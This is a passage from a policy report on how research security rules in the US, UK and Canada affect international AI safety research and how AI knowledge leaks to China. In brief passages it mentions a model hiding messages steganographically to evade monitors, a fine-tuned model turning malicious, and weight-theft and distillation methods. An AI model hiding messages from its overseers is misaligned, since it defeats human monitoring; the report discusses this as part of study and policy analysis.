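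Losing a foreign partner probably harms an AI researcher's work less than a life scientist's. Several of the life scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed depended on laboratories and machines in China. A team that studies deception in language models mainly needs computers, models and skilled people, and it can rent computers and download many models. AI researchers also routinely post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, so an American who stops writing papers with a colleague in Shanghai can still read that colleague's results as soon as they appear.

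But AI collaborations may be more likely to end in the first place, because governments single out the field as sensitive. In the NIH study, losses were also larger in fields with more joint American and Chinese work. Where the share of such papers was four percentage points higher, the estimated citation loss was about six points greater. AI research in the US relies heavily on people who took their first degree in China, many of whom have former classmates and supervisors there. Interviewees had also used their partnerships to recruit doctoral students and postdocs, which matters as much in AI as in biology.

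The NIH could frighten scientists because they relied on its funding, and losses were larger in fields where it paid for more of the research. University AI groups that depend on federal grants are in a similar position, but researchers at AI companies are not, although export law and their employers' secrecy may restrict them far more. The NIH results are therefore a better guide to academic AI research than to the field as a whole.

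Preprints should show the effect of new rules sooner, since a joint AI paper can appear within months of the first conversation. But joint papers are hard to count accurately, because indexes of journals and conferences can miss work that researchers release only as a preprint, and authors may change how they describe sensitive work.

Wagner tested the second possibility by comparing the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with those from 2019–2023. In a sample of about 9,000 papers with a Chinese address, the word "malware" became 83% less frequent, compared with 11% in computer science worldwide. "Cryptography" fell by 63%, compared with 6% worldwide, while the use of words about farming and education grew much faster than it did worldwide. Wagner interprets this as authors presenting their work in politically safer terms.

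The evidence that researchers avoid sensitive words to escape attention is mixed. In the Chinese sample, "drone" became more than seven times as frequent and "adversarial" more than five times, both well ahead of the world trend, and an author who wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to start mentioning drones. Most of the papers probably had no foreign co-author, so they are weak evidence of how international teams describe their work. But if even some joint teams avoid words such as "malware", a keyword search for international work on AI security will miss some of it.

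## What cross-border AI safety research exists, and where do the rules touch it?

Safety work makes up about 2% of AI research, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Allied governments share test methods and fund some research jointly, and scientists from rival countries write public reports together. Research security rules have little effect on these activities. The rules matter more when a university team wants to build or test something with a Chinese partner, especially with public money.

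### Counts of AI safety papers

The figures below come from the *ai safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project linked to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

| Country | AI safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited ones |
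|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory trained a machine learning model to find relevant articles, using a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns. A paper on protecting an image classifier from tampering would probably count alongside one on deceptive chatbots. The model sometimes includes articles that don't belong, and the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

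The observatory's figures have changed a good deal. It earlier counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. Its newer count for 2019–2024 has fewer American articles, even though the field was growing fast. The model or the underlying data must have changed, so the lower American share does not show a decline.

A narrower definition can also change the ranking. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers only research on AI bias and counts 389 papers with American authors and 79 with British ones. By that count, the UK is ahead of China.

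Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles in the observatory's count, followed by two Chinese institutions, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The American ban on defence money for work with listed institutions covers the academy, and the proposed ban on covered foreign collaborations would add Tsinghua.

Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. The series ends before Canada's affiliation policy and the American ban on defence spending took effect, so it can't show whether either changed co-authorship.

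Later counts could show an effect of the rules. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a joint paper once for every pair of countries among its authors, according to the *Documentation* for its cross-border data. It drops any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in authors' addresses could distort such small numbers. This precaution is sensible, but it could hide a real effect in Canada, which produces only about 250 safety articles a year. If Canada's joint papers with China fell from 30 to 20, the data would show a blank for that year.

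### What the safety institutes do together

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first of several public bodies for testing advanced AI. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, and the American body is part of NIST, the national standards agency. In 2024 these institutes and others formed an international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

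China is not a member. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a renewed focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name.

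The new name describes the network's published work fairly well. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. The members completed their first full guide, which is for outside evaluators, at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, and what to record. All of this is public, so a researcher in Beijing can use it without an export licence.

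The members don't publish everything. In a post published alongside the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous weapons data, cyber test sets and details of jailbreaks. To compare results on such tests, two institutes have to exchange the sensitive material privately. They can do this more easily than universities because they are government bodies, and Canada's affiliation policy doesn't cover research by the government's own scientists.

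Some governments have also made bilateral agreements. In May 2024 Britain and Canada announced the partnership described in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). According to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the institutes would exchange staff, and Britain would share its priority access to a national computing facility for their joint research. They also planned a research programme with the American institute on "systemic" safety, which concerns the hospitals, markets and other social systems that use AI.

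The ministerial statement sets no security conditions, but general rules still apply to the people involved. For example, a Canadian citizen on secondment to London from a Canadian institute needs no ATAS certificate, but an Iranian citizen who works for the same institute might need one.

Canada has a similar memorandum with Australia. The Australian government says the memorandum covers sharing information on AI risks and tools, joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems, and support for recognised testing guidelines.

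The closest cooperation may be military. In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian defence research agencies agreed to work together on AI and cyber security. They are interested in AI systems that stay trustworthy when skilled attackers target them, which is a safety problem by most definitions. According to the UK government's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research*, one programme already under way trains AI to defend computer networks on its own. Since the three governments chose each other as partners, rules meant to keep hostile states away from university research have little effect on this work.

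### Who can apply for shared grants

The Alignment Project is the main example of a jointly funded call. AISI leads it, and the other funders include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. The project opened in July 2025 as a £15 million fund. AISI reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

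Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country can apply to the Alignment Project for funding. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a university qualifies if its own country's research agency could fund it. Applicants state where their organisation is based, give its registration number, link to a record of their career and list their main collaborators with affiliations. They must also supply any information the funders need for due diligence, and the funders can remove an application if the answers don't satisfy them.

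The guidance lists no excluded countries or institutions and doesn't explain what would fail the checks. Under the written rules, a state university in Beijing could therefore apply, but it couldn't tell beforehand whether it had a chance. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so one could decline a project that another liked.

Canada's contribution is small and funds only Canadian research. Its institute offered up to $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR (2025). CIFAR is not one of the funders named in the federal affiliation policy, so a Toronto team could have to complete the attestation for a federal interpretability grant but face only the Alignment Project's checks for a very similar project funded through CIFAR.

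The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs its own Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI says eligible British and foreign universities and non-profits can apply.

### Work that includes Chinese scientists

The main scientific channels with China produce documents. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, came out in January 2025 and whose second followed a year later. Another produced the Singapore Consensus. A third, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings between American and Chinese scientists that has issued several joint statements. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) presents these meetings as a sign that cooperation can coexist with rivalry.

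Export law exempts published work like this, so the rule that most threatens it is the proposed US ban, which would limit federal travel money and grant-funded time.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have moved quickly in 2026, after little earlier contact. Officials from both countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues record, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contact had gone no further than that, and one consultant expected the September talks to start with something as basic as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the September meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue,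 but the Geneva one came earlier.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the system and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

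The part that most resembles research came in November, when Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If they do, American officials will be discussing test methods with Chinese officials while another part of the US government tries to stop grant holders from working with Chinese universities. The two positions are compatible, since officials can control what they share and a professor's project is harder to supervise, though the professors probably know more about the tests.

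Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in every major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither account describes any joint research. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, criticises China for not yet setting out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, leaving the United States to shape much of it.

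### A test with four partners

An invented project shows how the rules combine. A professor in Toronto, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at a London university, a university laboratory in California and a computer science department at a state university in Beijing want to test language models for dangerous abilities, measuring whether the models help novices grow a harmful virus or break into a computer. They suspect some models hide what they can do, so they plan to train those models further until the hidden abilities show, and to publish the training method. They will also write a private set of questions with a detailed answer key.

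In the first version the models are open-weight, national research agencies pay for each team's share, and no government lists the Beijing university.

**Canada.** Because the team will publish its training method, the project probably counts as advancing AI. The Toronto professor and everyone else named on the Canadian grant must attest that they have no current tie to a listed institution. The postdoc's Chinese citizenship is irrelevant, and so is an old degree from a listed university. But if the Beijing colleague also holds a part-time post at the Institute of Computing Technology, which is on the list, naming them would make the whole application ineligible.

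**The United Kingdom.** Here the postdoc's citizenship does matter. If ATAS covers the subject, the postdoc needs a certificate, and one from an earlier project can't be reused if the scope of the research has changed. Getting a certificate could delay the start by weeks or months. A postdoc on a Global Talent visa wouldn't need one. The London university will check the Beijing department, and UK Research and Innovation will ask how the team plans to manage the risks, but neither is required to refuse the project.

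**The United States.** The senior people in California disclose their foreign ties, complete security training and certify that they belong to no malign talent programme. As of early December 2026, they can then go ahead with the project because Congress has blocked the proposed ban on covered partners until 11 December. If the ban took effect, the laboratory could no longer spend its federal grant on the project, because a Chinese state university is a covered entity even if it is not on any list. The same restriction would apply to the professor in Toronto if they received part of the American grant.

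The answer key is the main export problem. The models are public and the training method soon will be, but the team never intends to publish the key, so the usual exemptions for public information don't apply. If the key contains controlled knowledge about a listed pathogen, sending it to Beijing from any of the three countries would probably require a licence. American law can also treat showing it to a Chinese citizen in London as a re-export to China, so the California team might need a licence to share it with the postdoc but not with a British colleague. A simple precaution is to keep the key in California and have the Beijing team send its models' answers there for marking.

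So the project can start if the postdoc gets a certificate and the key stays where it is. The table shows what happens when only one fact changes.

| Change | Toronto | London | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Same grant rules, plus a risk form if the developer is a partner on certain grants | Same checks; the developer decides on access | Borrowed weights are not exempt from export law |
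| Private money | The affiliation policy no longer applies | The public funder's questions disappear; ATAS remains | NSF conditions disappear; export law remains |
| A partner on government lists | Grant ineligible if the partner takes part | No automatic ban; the university and funder decide | No defence money; a licence for most private material if the partner is on the Entity List |

With closed models, the company that owns them makes the most important decision. It can refuse a Beijing university access for purely commercial reasons. If it insists on a right to veto publication, the California laboratory also loses the fundamental research exemption for its results. The government can also override the company. The US order of June 2026 would have cut off the professor, the postdoc and the Beijing team, along with any foreign citizens on the California staff.

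Private money makes the most difference in Canada, where the affiliation policy depends entirely on the grant, and the least in London, where the postdoc needs the certificate whoever pays. California is in between, because a foundation could pay for the project even under the proposed ban if the university could show that no federal overhead money supported it.

The three countries can treat the same listed partner very differently. Suppose the Beijing department belonged to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that Canada doesn't name. The team's Toronto members could keep their grant. Its California members could not use defence money, and although an NSF grant might still be lawful, few administrators would want to defend it so soon after the Pentagon's audit of 30 universities. The London members would have to judge the partnership for themselves.

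If the money is private and the partner is on both the Canadian and Pentagon lists, the Toronto professor breaks no federal grant rule. But under the broad reading of the American spending ban, the California laboratory could put defence funding for its whole university at risk.

### Obstacles on record

The best-documented interruptions to international safety testing in 2026 came from government actions outside the research security rules. The order on Fable and Mythos, which the Washington Examiner linked to a hacking incident connected to China, was based on export law. The White House also informally asked companies to hold models back from AISI, and neither action depended on anyone's grant or university affiliation.

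Company secrecy limits this research more constantly than the rules do. Even AISI needs developers' consent for access to their models, and an outside university has a weaker claim to it. Foreign safety teams therefore usually work with open models or with ordinary customer access.

Diplomacy explains other gaps. China is not a member of the institutes' network, and changing grant conditions would not alter that. There is also distrust among allies. At a 2026 meeting in Ottawa on the second *International AI Safety Report*, one policy advocate said that staff at leading AI companies worried that Washington was "not a reliable, good-faith actor", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. This is an anonymous, second-hand account of what people said in California, so it is weak evidence about the companies, but it does show that officials and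 experts in Ottawa were discussing whether to work around the United States.

Money is also short, though it is hard to say how much research this prevents. The French institute contributed advice to the Seoul meeting on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. The Alignment Project pays grant holders monthly in arrears except in unusual cases, which is harder for a small non-profit with salaries to pay than for a large university.

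Research security rules may well have stopped some AI safety projects, but this can't be seen in published statistics, because none of the three governments reports AI separately in its figures on refusals or ended partnerships. Moore told MPs about a sponsor that withdrew after a six-month wait for two Chinese doctoral students. This could be such a case, but Moore didn't tell them what the students were going to study.

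## How do AI models and knowledge leak, and which leaks can research rules stop?

AI knowledge can reach a rival state through joint research, company employees, break-ins, models' answers to customers, and publication. Research security rules were written mainly for joint research, and even there they can miss a partner whose funding source is hidden. They do little about the other routes, which probably matter more for the most advanced models.

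### Covertly funded academic work

An intelligence service can get useful research without stealing anything. For example, it might fund a project at a Chinese university, whose staff then invite a British colleague to contribute ideas, code and criticism. The British university may see only an ordinary academic partnership.

On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued a public alert about one such arrangement, involving the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) describes the institute as part of a state-owned conglomerate. MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". The MSS is China's Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence at home and spying abroad. More than 100 UK-linked academics had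 contributed to projects that the ministry funded through the institute, according to the alert as quoted in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The topics included AI, cyber security, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

AI safety researchers study steganography because a model might hide messages in harmless-looking text to get past the people or programs monitoring it. A method for finding such messages could also help a spy write ones that are harder to find.

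Times Higher Education reported that the academics had contributed unknowingly. MI5 said only that "in some cases" they may not have known the institute was paying, and that many had worked with it in good faith. Academics who knew the institute's name could have looked it up, though its links to the ministry were not clear. Those who had never heard of it would have had to ask their Chinese colleagues who funded them, which few people do.

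China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and accused British intelligence of undermining research cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the institute's link to the ministry, because the evidence is secret, but they can check that the institute funded work with British academics. Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reports that journalists at a local news site found three such papers within ten days of the alert. A university's research office could therefore do the same once it knew what name to search for.

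The figure of 100 academics is also easy to misread because it counts contributors, who could include both someone who helped to design a covert communications system and someone who commented on a draft about image recognition. Press coverage of the alert doesn't give the number of projects, the amount of money, a breakdown by topic or an example of a spying technique that the research improved.

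The existing rules were poorly suited to catching this. ATAS checks people coming to Britain, and most of these academics were presumably already there. Trusted Research advice was available, but a university that followed it could still have found nothing suspicious about the partner. Canada's attestation covers a researcher's own ties to listed institutions and support from them, so it could miss money that a listed institution gave to the research partner. American disclosure forms have the same weakness. The proposed US ban on covered foreign collaborations would have stopped federally funded work with any Chinese state university, whoever paid for the Chinese half, but it would have stopped all the harmless projects too.

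The alert named the institute and made its ties public, which makes it much harder to plead ignorance under the National Security Act 2023, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*. Assisting a foreign intelligence service carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, according to Jones (2026) in *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*. The act also covers taking a material benefit from such a service, so accepting the money can be an offence too. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to every vice-chancellor about ending the arrangements, but said international partnerships remained "vital".

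It was the first time MI5 had independently published an alert of this kind. Wonkhe infers that the usual private conversations with university leaders had not worked well enough. That is a guess, but it fits universities' complaint to MPs in June that the government would not declassify real British cases. Wonkhe also points to part of a 2023 academic freedom law that would let England's university regulator monitor some overseas funding. The government has not brought that part into force, and its purpose is to protect free speech rather than to catch spies.

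Academics can avoid a named institute, but the ministry can presumably fund research through another one. MI5 therefore advised them to find out who ultimately funds any collaboration with a Chinese institution. The advice is sound, but an individual professor often won't be able to follow it.

### Company insiders

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined the company as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer for training large models.

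The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged Ding uploaded more than 1,200 documents with over 14,000 pages, but prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages in their statement after the trial. The smaller figure probably covers only the documents that contained trade secrets. The government counted 105 of those, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

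While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then set up another Chinese company and became its chief executive. Ding told potential investors that the new company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning that December.

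In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

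The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

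No research security rule would have stopped Ding's thefts. The American ban on malign talent programmes applies to senior researchers on federal grants, and Google was paying Ding's salary. If the technology needed a deemed export licence, that licence would have authorised Ding to see it, because the job required it. Visa screening would not have helped much, because the thefts began three years after Google hired Ding, when a Chinese company was offering a better position.

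Google was better placed than any government to notice the theft, since Ding spent about 11 months moving files to an account on Google's own cloud service. Limits on copying, alerts for large uploads or a check on employees' outside businesses might have caught it early. The case also only partly fits the official account of Chinese state theft. The Chinese government's talent programmes and AI plans gave Ding a reason to think the files would be valuable in China, but the court did not find that Ding was working for that government. Published accounts of the case describe pitches to investors but no finished supercomputer.

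### Theft of model weights

Ding took knowledge about how to train models, which a thief who takes the weights of a finished model does not need.

Weights are files, so stealing them means getting access and copying a lot of data unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a much better chance of stopping it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

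In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might get at weights, from bribing staff to compromising suppliers. The report sets out five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The researchers thought the highest level would take years to reach and would need government help.

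Companies have been fairly open about the gap in their security. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminals and hackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Developers have probably improved their defences since then, but attackers also have better tools, and outsiders can rarely check how the two compare.

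No government or company seems to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a leading closed model. The known incidents are less serious. For example, the New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of employees' technical discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a careful thief would copy a model without removing the original and would have every reason to keep quiet.

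The clearest leak of restricted model weights came through a research programme. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta had checked applicants individually, but it could not control what they did with the files.

That incident matters for AI safety because some interpretability work needs the weights, and every laboratory that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from. The most relevant American research rule requires large universities to include cybersecurity in their research security programmes. Grant conditions on foreign partners do nothing to stop an intruder, and export law does little, because an intruder will not apply for a licence. For most outside safety teams, the sensible approach is to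 run experiments on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It takes many answers, and they are especially useful if they include the stronger model's steps in solving a problem. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, and the copy tends to be weakest on subjects the developer's questions did not cover.

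In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. A company can detect such a campaign only by noticing patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions about one skill.

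On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use to build competing models, so the alleged conduct is closer to breach of contract, or fraud where the accounts were false, than to espionage.

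Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington regards it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. All of these people have an interest in their answer, and none offered a measurement.

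The history of DeepSeek's R1, the model that first drew wide attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, supports the more modest view. DeepSeek described how it trained an early version to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without giving it worked examples. During peer review at *Nature*, the company denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its web data contained some AI-written text. The denial is weak evidence because DeepSeek had strong reasons to make it. But other groups soon got similar gains with the published method, so the method does work without a stronger model to copy. This doesn't show that later Chinese models, including those in the advisory, used the method to the same extent.

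A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind on the copied skills after American companies block most distillation. If they did, the American official would have a good case. The result would be unclear for a while, because Chinese developers could still train on answers they had already collected.

Research security rules do not affect distillation, because a company that wants to distil a model needs customer accounts rather than an academic collaborator. The useful controls are identity checks, limits on use and restrictions on showing a model's reasoning. These controls can hinder safety research, because an evaluator who sends a model 50,000 systematic questions about deception and stores every answer looks a lot like someone preparing to distil it. Companies could avoid the confusion by registering outside evaluators, as long as the process is quick and does not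 depend on knowing someone at the company.

### Publication and open weights

China's AI developers could learn much of what they know from published research. In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Engineers in Beijing could read it on the same day as engineers in California. No rule prevented this, and the principle of free publication for fundamental research exists partly to allow it.

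Releasing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a paper, because the recipient does not have to repeat the training. In 2024 Reuters found that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a military assistant called ChatBIT. They adapted the 13-billion-parameter model using only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China. The company said that an outdated model was irrelevant when China was spending so much on its own models.

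The case shows that the Chinese military can use what Americans publish. It is poor evidence that this gave China something it lacked, because Chinese companies were by then releasing comparable models. To prevent such transfers, a government would have to stop companies from releasing model weights, which would have effects far beyond research security.

### The routes compared

| Route | What leaks | Best-documented case | Would research security rules stop it? |
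|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly funded academic work | Ideas, methods, advice | More than 100 UK-linked academics on CGTRI projects | Sometimes, if someone identifies the real funder |
| Company insiders | Trade secrets on chips, software and training systems | Ding, with 105 documents that the government called trade secrets | No; company security might |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | No confirmed state theft of a leading model; restricted Llama weights leaked in 2023 | Hardly; university cybersecurity rules help if a university holds a copy |
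| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, by Anthropic's count | No; developers control access |
| Publication and open weights | Published methods and whole models | ChatBIT, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model | No; the rules mostly protect publication |

The numbers in the third column measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the routes. For example, an exchange with a chatbot is worth far less than a document about chip design. The routes are easier to compare using the last column. Research rules are most relevant to university work, but companies hold the most valuable secrets about advanced models.

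### Did university collaboration build China's AI industry?

Some American politicians blame universities for much of China's progress. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republicans on the House committees on China and on education counted more than 8,800 publications from the previous decade that had American defence funding and co-authors in China. Some of the work had clear military uses. But the count covers all of science, and most of the work was public anyway, so it cannot show how much of China's success in AI came from American universities.

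The career histories of China's AI developers are better evidence. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in eastern China.

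DeepSeek may be unusual, because it has deliberately hired young graduates of Chinese universities. Moonshot's founder has an American doctorate, and American-trained scientists hold senior posts elsewhere in Chinese AI. A quarter of a team can also matter a great deal if it includes the people who set the direction. Even so, an industry that relied mainly on American universities could not staff one of its best laboratories mostly with people who had never been at one.

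Politicians use "collaboration" to mean a doctorate at an American university, a joint paper or a job at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, but a ban on joint grants would affect only some of the joint papers. It would not have stopped Liang from studying in Zhejiang, or DeepSeek's staff from reading about the transformer. So the claim that university collaboration is a main source of China's AI progress lacks good evidence. It is much easier to believe that some joint projects have helped Chinese defence laboratories with particular problems.

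Knowledge also flows from China to the West. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory showed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that very deep neural networks are much easier to train if each layer can pass its input straight on to later layers and only has to learn a correction. The transformer uses the same technique, so the American models that officials now want to protect rest partly on work done in Beijing. Many Western groups have also adopted a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024, which scores several of a model's answers to the same question against one another.

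AI safety researchers benefit from open-weight models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They tested this on OpenAI's models and on an open-weight model from Alibaba, whose weights other teams could then use to look for the cause. Even an American safety laboratory cannot download a closed American model to do this.

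None of this needed a formal partnership, which weakens the case both for and against openness. If Western researchers can learn from Chinese papers and weights without co-authors in China, they lose less when a rule ends a joint project. They still lose early discussion, access to unpublished results and a sense of which methods failed. The experience of American life scientists whose work suffered after the NIH investigations suggests that these things have some value, at least in laboratory science.

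### The security services' reply

Security officials can reasonably object to relying on counts of known cases, because covert transfers are meant to stay hidden and the known ones are mainly those that went wrong. In a joint speech with the head of the FBI in July 2022, the head of MI5 described a strategy of "a thousand grains of sand", in which China gathers information through many channels besides professional spies. Under such a strategy, each piece of information is worth little on its own, and an investigator who examined one paper or one visiting student would find nothing alarming.

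In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness thought that lasting contacts, which let China steer research towards subjects it cares about, were just as important as the case officials tend to picture, in which a student comes into the laboratory, takes something and leaves. The CGTRI arrangement fits the witness's description quite well, because the funder could choose which research to pay for without anyone having to copy a file.

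Security specialists also argue that universities doing open research still have things worth stealing. Times Higher Education's *Educating academics will ease UK universities’ foreign influence crisis* argues that knowledge of a field and connections in it can be as valuable as the technology. It cites a 2018 cyberattack on the Australian National University, in which the attackers went after personal and academic records, not research data. Such records could help a foreign intelligence service find and cultivate people who will later be important.

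People also can't take back know-how once they have shared it, as the British minister who defended ATAS pointed out. This is the strongest reason to check partners in advance, even if checks sometimes stop a harmless project.

These arguments justify caution, but they don't show how large the hidden transfers are. Undercounting suggests that the true number is higher than the known one, but the difference could be slight or vast. Critics of the rules have the same problem counting collaborations that researchers never proposed. Unlike the critics, MI5 can investigate and publish some of what it finds, as it did in September. It also said in the 2022 speech that more than 50 students linked to the Chinese military had left Britain after the government tightened ATAS, but that figure doesn't measure what the students had learned or would have learned.

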